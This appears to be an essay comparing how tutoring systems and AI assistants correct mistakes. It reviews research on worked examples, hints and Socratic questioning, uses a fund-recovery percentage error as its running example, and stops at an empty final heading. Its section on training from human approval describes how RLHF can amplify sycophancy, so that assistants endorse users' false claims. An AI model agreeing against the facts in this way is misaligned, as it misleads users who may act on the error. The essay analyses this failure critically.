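# Answering, Hinting or Questioning: What Tutoring Systems Show About AI Assistants That Challenge Users

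## How tutoring systems help, and how their help is measured

A tutoring system is software that sets problems, judges a learner's work and gives help on it. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1960s for subjects including school algebra, college physics, database queries and the repair of aircraft electronics. They have also used them to study which kinds of help leave people able to do the work on their own. The same question now arises for general AI assistants such as ChatGPT. When a user makes a mistaken claim, an assistant can correct it, give a hint, ask a question or let the claim pass, and its developers have to decide which it should do.

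### What a tutoring system does

VanLehn (2006), in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, describes tutoring software as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as a physics problem that takes a few minutes or an hour. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes towards a solution, such as entering an equation or drawing an arrow. The software compares the step with what it accepts as correct, then responds. Simpler programs have no inner loop and mark only the final answer before moving on. VanLehn reserves the term "intelligent tutoring system" for software with an inner loop.

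Tutoring systems differ mostly in when they respond. Andes, a physics tutor, immediately turns a correct step green and a wrong one red, but gives a hint only if the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which was the most widely used intelligent tutor in the world when VanLehn wrote, also offers a hint without being asked after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer. Sherlock, which taught Air Force technicians to find faults in electronics, interrupts only when a step would badly damage the equipment or seriously injure the technician.

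All of this assumes that someone has settled what counts as correct. Sherlock's designers found that instructors at two air bases had not agreed on this. One base cared more about repair time and the other about the cost of spare parts. The program's messages therefore state what an action saves and what it uses up, without calling it wrong. This problem rarely comes up in algebra or introductory physics.

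### Telling, hinting and questioning

Telling means stating the answer or the correction outright, with or without an explanation.

Graded hints are a fixed series of hints on one step, from general to specific. VanLehn gives an example from Andes in which a student must draw the acceleration of an elevator that is moving down and slowing. The first hint points out that the elevator is slowing down. The second states the rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion. The third applies the rule to the elevator. The last, called the bottom-out hint, gives the answer to the step by telling the student to draw the arrow straight up. A student who asks for every hint is therefore given the answer, but only after several chances to work it out.

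Socratic questioning means using questions to lead a person to find and correct an error, without stating the correction. In its classic form, the tutor takes the wrong answer at face value and asks questions until the student sees that it leads to an absurd conclusion. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies of tutoring across many subjects and levels of expertise. In these studies, tutors usually ask an open question, comment briefly on the first answer and then draw out a better one with smaller questions, though novices often skip that last stage and lecture. Even good tutors do not use Socratic questioning all the time, contrary to a common assumption. Tutors do deal with nearly every error, but indirectly. In one of the studies they directly acknowledged only 24 per cent of errors, and other researchers saw them use pauses and prompts that let the student notice the mistake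 and save face.

Students do not always use help as designers intend. Some click rapidly through the hints to reach the bottom-out hint, which researchers call a form of help abuse. Others make many wrong guesses rather than ask for a hint. Designers have tried deducting points for each request, delaying the last hint, and having the system offer help unasked after three wrong steps.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "My fund fell 20 per cent, so a 20 per cent rise will put me back where I started." A fund worth 100 falls to 80, and a 20 per cent rise then adds 16, bringing it to 96. To get back to 100 it needs a 25 per cent rise, because the missing 20 is a quarter of 80. In general, after losing a fraction $p$ the fund must gain $p/(1-p)$, so a fund that halves must then double. The error can be checked just like one in an algebra class, but this user did not ask for a lesson and may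 be about to make a financial decision. Later sections show what each kind of help would look like in this case.

### How researchers measure learning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used most of these methods, one of which went wrong the first time.

The researchers recruited 354 people in the United States to solve 15 fraction problems, and randomly assigned some of them to have an AI assistant (GPT-5, in a sidebar) for the first 12. Random assignment matters because people who choose a kind of help differ from people who don't, perhaps in skill or patience, and this might explain any later difference between them. After the twelfth problem, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted the same three problems alone. A test like this, taken after the help has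 been removed, is called an unaided test. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these three problems and the control group 74 per cent.

To compare results across trials with different tests, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Here the SDs were 0.41 in the AI group and 0.34 in the control group, which combine to about 0.38:

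$$\frac{0.74 - 0.57}{0.38} \approx 0.45$$

The AI group scored 0.45 SD below the control group. On a bell curve, that would put its average member at about the 33rd percentile of the control group, though scores on three problems don't fit a bell curve well. A smaller effect of 0.2 SD moves an average learner from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. In VanLehn's review, human tutors and step-by-step tutoring systems were both around 0.75 SD better than no tutoring.

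The 0.45 SD loss is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who did not know fractions. But someone with GPT-5 in the sidebar could pass that screen without knowing fractions. They excluded 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they based exclusions on a pretest taken before anyone had help, and the loss fell to 0.20 SD.

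A pretest also shows how much each person had left to learn. Rises from 40 to 70 per cent and from 80 to 90 per cent both close half the gap to a perfect score.

Researchers must also decide what to test and when. If the fund owner can say "25 per cent" a minute after reading it, he or she may simply be remembering the number. Memory alone is less helpful in a test of transfer, meaning success on problems that differ from those practised. Such a test might ask how much a fund must gain to recover from a fall of 40 per cent, or where a price ends up if a shop raises it by 10 per cent and then cuts it by 10 per cent (at 99 per cent of the original). Delay matters too, since people can remember a correction that afternoon and forget it within a week. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they cannot tell whether the loss lasts for hours or days. The lack of a delayed test is common.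 *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) surveys recent trials of AI help in mathematics, reading, programming and the checking of claims, and concludes that none of them substitutes for a delayed test of how well people verify things.

The remaining measure is time spent, which is easy to misread. If two methods teach equally well, the faster one is better, and telling is usually the fastest. But students can also save time by skipping practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned. The study relied on differences in how easily AI could do each problem and in whether anyone supervised the students, not on random assignment, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial, though it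 covers nearly three years of ordinary use.

### Why success with help is not learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students. One group practised mathematics with "GPT Base", an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used "GPT Tutor", which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used textbooks and other traditional resources. GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48 per cent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 per cent. When the researchers then took the AI away, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent below the control group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss, but the large gain in practice did not lead to a similar gain without the AI.

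A practice grade measures the student and the software together, so it goes up whether the student or the software solves the problems. Anyone who looked only at practice grades would have recommended GPT Base over textbooks.

Bad answers from the AI cannot explain Liu and colleagues' result, because they gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance. People in both groups saw the correct solution after submitting a wrong answer, but the AI also let its users get the answer before trying. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with the AI said they mainly used it that way. They went on to solve 65 per cent of the test problems, against 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification. These groups had looked alike on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have affected their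 scores.

Help does not always do harm, either. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that in a board game scored by discs held out of 64, players with an AI assistant finished with about 27 discs, against 22 for players without one. In later rounds without AI, the advantage was a quarter of a disc, indistinguishable from zero. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), perhaps because weaker players relied on it more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) also found AI-assisted scores misleading, as predictions based on them overestimated how well people would do on logic puzzles without the AI.

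### The assistance dilemma

Tutors can also give too little help. In a 2007 review of experiments with Cognitive Tutor systems, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the problem of how much help to give and how much to withhold, so that a person learns most, the "assistance dilemma". *Assistance dilemma*, a short summary from the learning research centre LearnLab, lists the risks and benefits of each choice. Students who get too little help may flounder, get frustrated and waste time, though having less help also makes students construct knowledge for themselves. Students who get too much may stop engaging or fail to form lasting memories of what they were given, though more help can provide information they would never have come up with.

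Teachers have long disagreed about how much help to give students, with some favouring direct instruction and others discovery. Koedinger and Aleven thought the right amount depends on the goal and on what the student already knows, and that research should find out how. A fund owner who understands percentages but typed in a hurry needs different help from one who has never noticed that the second 20 per cent applies to a smaller sum.

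DT Tutor, an experimental system, calculates whether and how to help. For each action it could take next, including doing nothing, it estimates how likely the student is to learn, to become frustrated or to get the next step right. It weights each outcome by a value and chooses the action with the highest expected total. VanLehn thought this approach was clearly appropriate but needed a great deal of data from real students. Someone also has to decide how much frustration a given amount of learning is worth.

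### What training on approval rewards

General assistants come out of a process that mostly does not ask whether anyone learned anything. A developer first trains a language model to continue text. People then compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score $r$, such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

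Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce replies that score highly, without letting it differ too much from its original version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Its weakness here is that raters are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views, as Sharma and colleagues found in existing comparison data (summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how training acts on such a preference. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when the facts do not warrant it.) In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reply's reward score and $\beta$ is how strongly the developer optimises for reward.

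Suppose, for illustration, that the untuned model agrees with the fund owner 30 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the error, and that raters have a mild bias towards agreement, preferring the agreeing reply in 60 per cent of comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1). At $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 39 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 5$ it agrees 76 per cent of the time, even though raters' preferences are the same. If the original model almost never endorses the false claim, there is little agreement to amplify, and if raters on balance prefer accurate corrections, training makes agreement less common. Raters' preferences don't affect the reward when it comes from a proof checker or a software test.

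The way models are trained also favours immediate answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) points out that the text models first learn from is full of questions followed directly by answers, and that raters then typically judge one reply at a time. A question that proves useful only three turns later looks like a failure to help when it is rated. In an example from *CollabLLM* (2025), a user asks for code to split a text file into words but leaves out important details. One reply guesses the details and gives a complete-looking but wrong program, while the other asks what the user wants. A reward for helpfulness scored the wrong program higher, and a reward for correctness gave both replies zero, since the second had not answered yet. The question scored well above the program only when the researchers also counted what happened over the next two or three turns.

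## The case for giving the answer

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) make the best-known argument for teaching by telling in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. They define learning as a change in long-term memory, and argue that people new to a subject learn most when someone shows them exactly what to do and how to do it. They advocate direct instruction, by which they mean a full explanation of the concepts and procedures a student needs, not just the answer. In *Putting Students on the Path to Learning*, Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) recommend explaining first and then having students practise while a teacher corrects them.

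### Working memory and the cost of search

The argument starts from working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about. New information fades from it within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it. It holds about seven items, or perhaps only four. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that someone who has to work with the items, rather than just remember them, may manage only two or three.

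These limits apply only to unfamiliar material. Expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game far better than novices can after a brief look, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The advantage comes from the large store of familiar positions in their long-term memory.

A novice facing a new problem has no such store and has to search, trying one move after another while keeping the goal and the partial results in mind. This search takes up working memory that learning needs. The novice can also find the right move without noticing why it worked, so people can solve problems for long periods and learn almost nothing.

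A worked example is a problem already solved, with every step shown and explained. The student doesn't have to search for a solution and can attend to why each step follows from the last. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper found that algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the equivalent problems themselves. Other researchers have repeated the result with many kinds of learners and materials, and Clark and colleagues report that it extends to transfer problems.

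Clark and colleagues agree with critics that people have to construct knowledge for themselves, but they think a student can do this while reading a book or listening to a lecture. They write that "withholding information from students does not facilitate the construction of knowledge," and add that a student who works out a wrong answer alone is likely to remember it later, even after seeing the right one. They also cite a 2004 experiment by David Klahr and Milena Nigam on whether children who discover a scientific principle understand it better than children who are taught it. Far fewer children learned the principle by discovery than from being taught, and those who did were no better at applying it elsewhere.

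Most of this evidence compares explanation with little or no help, so it is weaker evidence against hints or questions. A student looking for an algebra method alone is much worse off than one whose tutor responds to every step. Clark and colleagues extend their conclusion to "partial guidance", in which they include group problem-solving with prompts or hints, but students in the classic worked-example experiments solved the comparison problems without a tutor.

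### When examples stop helping

The advantage of worked examples shrinks as students learn more and eventually reverses, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. A student who can already produce the solution gains nothing from reading it, and following someone else's steps takes more effort than carrying out familiar ones. Clark and colleagues therefore want teachers to withdraw the explanations gradually. A teacher might leave the last step of one example blank, then the last two steps of the next, and so on until the student is solving whole problems.

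Worked examples can also fail because of poor design. If a student has to keep matching a diagram to text elsewhere on the page, the matching can use as much working memory as searching for a solution would have.

Students are not good at choosing the right amount of help. In studies that Clark reviewed in the 1980s, weaker students who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it but learned less from it. So did stronger students who chose a more guided version, apparently because they expected to succeed with little effort. This is a problem for any developer who relies on users' ratings to decide how much an assistant should explain.

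### Worked examples against a tutoring system

Tutored practice is a harder test for worked examples than unaided practice. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2015), in *The efficiency of worked examples compared to erroneous examples, tutored problem solving*, ran two experiments over several sessions in chemistry classrooms, comparing four kinds of computer-based material:

- worked examples
- tutored problems, which students solved with help from the software
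- erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing mistakes for the student to find and correct
- ordinary problems with no help

Students did equally well on the tests whichever material they had used, but those with worked examples spent 46 to 68 per cent less time learning in the first experiment and 48 to 69 per cent less in the second. They also reported less mental effort. In a companion paper, *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* (2015), the same researchers asked why the more elaborate help had produced no extra learning, and left the question open.

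This supports giving the answer only because it is faster. Students did not learn more from worked examples than even from unaided problems, although Sweller's account predicts that novices would. But the tutoring software took longer and taught no more, and people using an assistant are usually less patient than chemistry students.

The comparison also showed no expertise reversal. McLaren and others reported in 2014 on the same four kinds of material, with 179 students at two US high schools. They had expected worked examples and tutored problems to suit students who knew less, and the other two kinds to suit those who knew more, but they found no such pattern. Perhaps even the better-prepared students in these classes were still close to novices. Either way, having an assistant guess a user's expertise and adjust its explanations to match may help less than the theory suggests.

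### An ordinary chatbot in a timed assignment

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested what students learn when a chatbot can both explain a topic and do the work for them. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly assigned students to rooms where AI was allowed or forbidden. Students in the AI rooms had a ChatGPT account open, running GPT-4o with no special instructions, and about two-thirds of them used it. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. A week later the students returned for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect this, and none had studied for it.

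On the first test, students in the AI-forbidden group got 56.3 per cent of the questions right, and those allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD ($p = 0.021$). A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. This result is less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if AI had no effect ($p = 0.068$), which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Graders who did not know which group a student was in, together with an AI grader, also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher, with similar uncertainty ($p = 0.083$).

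The first test has a different weakness, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during it. When the students who admitted this are excluded, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules in the second session a week later, so the gain there is in some ways better evidence, although it is smaller and noisier.

Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes think the chatbot made each minute of reading more productive by tutoring students, but also removed a reason to read by writing for them, since the essay would be good anyway. The average gain suggests that the first effect was larger in their experiment.

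To look at the two effects separately, a research assistant read the students' chat logs and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who were not allowed AI.

| What students used the chatbot for | Share of AI users | Test at once | Test a week later | First essay (AI allowed) | Second essay (no AI) |
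|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with it, mainly for explanations | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Having it do the work, mainly drafting | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had the chatbot write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later they had lost the whole advantage. Because students chose how to use the chatbot, those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, or more worried about the test, and might have done better anyway. The last row describes only about six people, and its test result a week later is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The middle row counts against the idea that drafting by AI is harmful in itself, because these students had the chatbot do some of their writing and still did at least as well on both tests as those who mostly asked for explanations.

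Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 SD when they pooled 14 other studies in which researchers randomly gave students AI tools and then tested them without the tools. Some of those tools had been designed specifically for teaching, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots.

### Two trials in which people learned less

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Bastani and colleagues on the GPT-4 trial described above, found the opposite with GPT Base, their ordinary chat interface. The trial took place at a high school in Turkey and covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students practised with or without AI, then took an exam with no help. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

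The 17 per cent loss in the GPT Base group is about 0.2 standard deviations. The group that used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, scored 0.004 below the control group on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes, because its instructions included the correct solution and a list of common errors. The researchers also instructed it to withhold the full solution and to ask what the student had tried. The trial therefore cannot show how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from holding back answers and how much from having correct ones.

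Bastani and colleagues think that copying harmed learning more than bad answers did. When GPT Base tended to use faulty reasoning on a practice problem, its users did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic slips also lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, though students who were following the solution should have caught more of the slips. The chat logs are also consistent with copying, since students with GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer.

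Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger loss among working adults. They asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of the developers had used it before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone got a brief description of the concepts they needed, and after the tasks they took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a loss of 0.74 SD ($p = 0.01$), with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

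The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. Developers who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Those who started with a question or two and then handed over the coding averaged 35 per cent, and those who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. The other three groups scored much higher. Seven people asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaging 65 per cent. Three asked for code and an explanation together and averaged 68 per cent, and two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood averaged 86 per cent.

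These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that the analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and the scores. The twelve people in the three better patterns averaged about 69 per cent, close to the average for developers who had no AI. Even if their approach protected them, there is little sign that it taught them more than working alone would have.

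### Whether explanation did the harm

Someone who favours telling can reply that these trials show the harm of letting the AI do the work, which nobody in the debate recommends. Clark and colleagues recommend explaining first and practising afterwards. In the Turkish classrooms the teacher had already explained the topic, and GPT Base let students skip the practice. Copying its answer is much like clicking straight through to a bottom-out hint. The developers who delegated their coding also skipped the part of the task that would have taught them the library.

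I think this reply is mostly right about what caused the losses.

It fits the evidence of copying in Turkey and the result described earlier, in which people with correct GPT-5 solutions available still did worse when working alone. There is also some direct evidence that AI explanations can teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people practised mathematics. Those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT made learning gains of 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. That comparison does not show whether hints or questions would have done better.

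Randomized evidence on how people use the same AI tool is more mixed. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners away from handing the work to the AI, for example with written guidance or a requirement to take notes. Scores rose by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of them. In the fifth, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. In the sixth, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT. One of the four successes is the Turkish trial, which steered students by withholding answers, so it can also be cited in favor of hints.

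The reply also leaves a practical problem, because users decide whether to read the explanation an assistant offers, and that probably depends on what they are trying to do. The Middlebury students had a fixed period to fill and could win prizes for correct test answers. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as they could, and the Turkish students' practice work counted towards their grades. People using an assistant at work are often closer to the developers, since they have a task to finish, and they won't be quizzed afterwards.

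### What this view recommends for the fund owner

The person who expects a 20 per cent rise to undo a 20 per cent fall has already made an attempt, so correcting them doesn't deprive them of practice. It is closer to the corrective feedback that Clark and colleagues recommend than to the copying in Turkey. On Clark and colleagues' view, the assistant should give the right figure and a short worked example: "You'd need a 25 per cent rise. If the fund started at 100, it's now at 80. A 20 per cent rise would add only 16, which gets you to 96. To get back to 100, the fund has to gain 20, which is a quarter of 80."

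The reply shows every number, so the user does not have to remember the old value, the new value and the percentage while working out what went wrong. Given a question such as "What is the second 20 per cent a percentage of?", a novice would have to search for the answer and might settle on another wrong one or give up before making the decision.

If the user wants to learn the method, the assistant could add a second example with a different loss. A fund that falls 10 per cent goes from 100 to 90 and has to gain 10 on 90, or about 11 per cent, to recover. The assistant could then set up a third example and leave the division to the user. A user who clearly knows percentages and was just typing quickly would need only "25 per cent, since the rise is on the smaller amount".

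## The case for hints in steps

A worked example gives the fund owner every number, including any they could have found alone. A step-based tutor divides the problem into steps and helps only where the student needs it. The best-known step-based tutors are Andes, the physics tutor described earlier, and the Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs from Carnegie Mellon University that includes the Algebra Cognitive Tutor.

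### How the software judges a step

A Cognitive Tutor contains a model of the skill it teaches, written as a set of small if-then rules. One rule for solving equations might be "if a number multiplies the unknown, divide both sides by that number". After each entry, the software checks whether the student has made a move that its rules allow. The model also contains faulty rules, which produce common mistakes. If an entry matches a faulty rule, the software can respond to that particular mistake. If it matches no rule at all, the software can only mark it wrong.

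The software also has to recognise correct steps written in unusual ways. *Learning with an algebra computer tutor* (Sale and Muldner) describes a program that does this by calculation, so it accepts both $x = yab$ and $x = a \cdot y(b)$ without a stored list of every correct version.

Someone applying the correct rules to the fund problem would find the value after the fall, then the amount lost, and then divide the loss by the remaining value. A faulty rule, "a rise of the same percentage cancels a fall", would produce the owner's 20 per cent. Someone who answered 125 per cent would have made a different mistake. The original 100 is 125 per cent of the remaining 80, but the fund already has the first 100 per cent. This person knows that the rise applies to the smaller amount, and needs a hint about subtraction instead.

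Each step has its own series of hints, as in the elevator example. Sale and Muldner print one of the geometry tutor's series, in which one hint is a question about how to get a circle's radius from its diameter. Hints can therefore overlap with Socratic questioning, but a series of hints ends with the answer even if the student never replies.

An assistant using this method would first tell the fund owner that a 20 per cent rise won't quite get them back to where they started. It would then have three hints available:

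1. "The fall was 20 per cent of what you started with. The rise will be a percentage of what's left."
2. "To find the rise you need, divide the amount you lost by the amount you have now."
3. "If you started with 100, you lost 20 and have 80. 20 divided by 80 is 25 per cent, so you need a 25 per cent rise."

### Why a series might teach more than an answer

An assistant that explains has to guess how much the user already knows, but one that gives hints in steps doesn't, because users stop asking when they have enough help. An owner who was just typing in a hurry can stop after the first hint, while one who is confused about percentages can ask twice more and get the answer the assistant would otherwise have explained at the start. This also partly answers Sweller's objection to leaving novices to search, since they can end the search whenever they like.

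Borek, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?*, compared hints with more help and with less. Undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon used a simulated chemistry laboratory to work out how to heat food on a camping trip by mixing two solutions. They had to discover that the temperature rise is proportional to the solutions' concentration. One group got no hints. A second group could ask for hints at three levels, and the software interrupted only when students were far off track. A third group had to follow an instruction at every step, and got an error message even if they took a different correct route.

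The group with hints scored 62 per cent on written questions that tested understanding, compared with 54 per cent for the group with instructions and 47 per cent for the group with no hints. All three groups scored between 60 and 63 per cent on standard exercises like those in the lesson. The students' comments suggest why the other two groups did worse on the written questions. One student given instructions complained, "It's like communist chemistry", and one given no hints wrote that the exercise "makes me feel really stupid".

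This is weak evidence for hints. Technical faults removed 63 students, all from the two groups with added help, which left only 16 in the group with hints. The researchers then excluded seven more people for scoring very low on the final test, the outcome the study was meant to measure. They report $p = 0.007$ for the difference in understanding, but the test statistic they give implies about 0.027, so 0.007 is probably a misprint. The instructions were also a poor version of telling. They mostly specified which flask to pick up next, whereas Clark and colleagues want teachers to explain the concept and then let students practise.

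In the Turkish trial, students who had GPT Tutor's hints did no better than those without AI.

### How often students misuse hints

The case for hints depends on students reading a general hint and trying to use it before they ask for the next one, but many don't. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues cite a 2006 finding that 30 per cent of students' actions were consecutive requests for help, made too quickly for the students to have read the hints.

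Other students avoid help they need. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found in 2000 that students frequently failed to ask for a hint after several errors, according to Razzaq and Heffernan in *Hints*. Guessing can be quicker than reading a hint, especially on multiple-choice questions. Some students also believe that only weak people ask for help, or that asking will lower the program's estimate of their skill. The second belief is sometimes right, since some designers deduct points for hints.

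Estimates of how common these habits are depend heavily on the definition. In 2004 Aleven and colleagues classed 72 per cent of the student actions they observed as unproductive help-seeking, which included abuse and avoidance. When members of the same group later built a program to correct such behaviour, it flagged only 17 per cent of actions as errors. The students were different, but the gap is so large that the earlier definition was probably also much stricter.

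### Teaching students to use hints better

That program was the Help Tutor, which ran alongside the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. It had its own model of when a student should try a step, ask for a hint or spend longer reading one, and it displayed a message when the student did something else. It did not block the student's choice, because the researchers wanted students to learn to choose well.

Roll and colleagues tested it in two classroom experiments, with 60 students in 2005 and 84 in 2006. In the second experiment they added a short lesson on asking for help, with videos of good and bad examples, and exercises in which students judged how well they knew each skill. The comparison groups used the ordinary geometry tutor.

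Students did use hints better. They made fewer help-seeking errors, spent longer reading hints and asked for the bottom-out hint less often, although these improvements became reliable only after extended use. Some improvements lasted after the support ended. In the month after the second experiment, students who had received the support spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for another, while the comparison group spent 8 seconds ($p < 0.01$). They also tended to stop asking for hints earlier in the series, though this difference was less certain ($p = 0.06$).

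They did not learn more geometry in either experiment. This was surprising because, in the first experiment, students who made more help-seeking errors had learned less (a correlation of −0.42). Roll and colleagues doubt that the improvement in behaviour was too small to affect test scores, because they would then have expected at least a trend, and the groups scored almost the same.

Another of their explanations is that students who don't care about geometry both misuse hints and learn little. If so, the misuse is mostly a symptom of not caring, and slowing down students' clicks won't make them think about what a hint means. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes a related suggestion from the same researchers, that students may already know how to use hints well but prefer a correct answer now to a benefit later. If this is also true of people who use AI assistants, teaching them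 how to prompt may not fix over-reliance, because a user in a hurry can know how to ask for a hint and still ask for the answer.

Changing the help itself has worked better. Roll and colleagues cite one experiment in which students learned more from hints that stated a principle than from hints about what to do next, and another in which they learned more from questions that prompted deep reflection than from conventional hints.

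### When the last hint works as an example

Some students who click straight to the answer may be learning from it. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints* notes that they typically study the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, for some time before following it. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) suggests that these students are looking for a worked example and that the bottom-out hint is the closest thing the software offers. A student who wants to see a solution and work out the reason for it has to click past the general hints first.

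To test this, Shih and colleagues used the logs of the Geometry Cognitive Tutor to estimate how long each student spent thinking about bottom-out hints. The logs record only the time between actions, and a student may think about a hint before entering the answer or afterwards, during the next step. They therefore added two estimates:

$$\text{thinking time} \approx (T_1 - E) + (T_2 - T_0)$$

Here $T_1$ is the student's usual time between seeing the hint and entering the correct answer, and $E$ is the time it takes to type an answer, about one second. $T_2$ is the usual time on the next step, and $T_0$ is the usual time on a step when the student did not need a bottom-out hint on the previous step. If a student takes 9 seconds to enter the answer and then 12 seconds on a step that would normally take 10, the estimate is (9 − 1) + (12 − 10) = 10 seconds. Shih and colleagues used medians so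 that a student who left the room for 20 minutes would not distort the result.

Students who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints learned more. Among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, thinking time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain, compared with 0.23 for total time spent working. Among 19 students whose version also asked them to justify correct answers, Shih and colleagues could measure some of the thinking more directly, and the correlation was 0.41. Thinking time was almost unrelated to pretest scores, so prior knowledge of geometry alone does not explain the result. But students who try harder may both think longer and learn more, and the groups were very small.

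If they are right, the number or speed of a student's clicks is a poor measure of abuse. Two students can click through the same hints equally fast, and then one copies the answer while the other works out where it came from. This may also help explain the Help Tutor's disappointing result. It reduced requests for bottom-out hints, but some of the requests it discouraged may have come from students who were learning from those hints.

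Skipping the general hints would matter less if they taught no more than the last one does. Sale and Muldner tested this with 12 algebra problems. They gave some undergraduates only general hints, which described the next goal and then the operation needed, and others only bottom-out hints, which stated the exact equation to enter. After adjusting for pretest scores, the two groups did about equally well on the final test ($p = 0.75$), but with only 47 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. They also cite an earlier estimate from the logs of Andes that students who saw a hint learned the rule behind it only about 25 per cent of the time, about equally for both kinds of hint.

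Heavy use of the two kinds had different results, however. In Sale and Muldner's regression, which allows for pretest scores, ten extra bottom-out hints went with a final score 3.7 points lower out of 40, while ten extra general hints went with almost no difference. Sale and Muldner interpret their results differently, saying that students who looked at more general hints learned more and that the number of bottom-out hints made little difference. The regression suggests that an occasional answer is harmless, but students who needed the answers to many steps ended up behind. The experiment cannot show whether the answers held them back or whether they were struggling anyway.

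A designer could also offer worked examples openly, so that students don't have to click through hints to get them. LearnLab's *Ringenberg Examples-as-Help* summarises an experiment in which some students got worked examples as help and others got hints. The students with examples solved fewer homework problems and spent less time on them. Roll and colleagues take the experiment as a sign that examples may work better than conventional hints.

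### Whether beginners should try first

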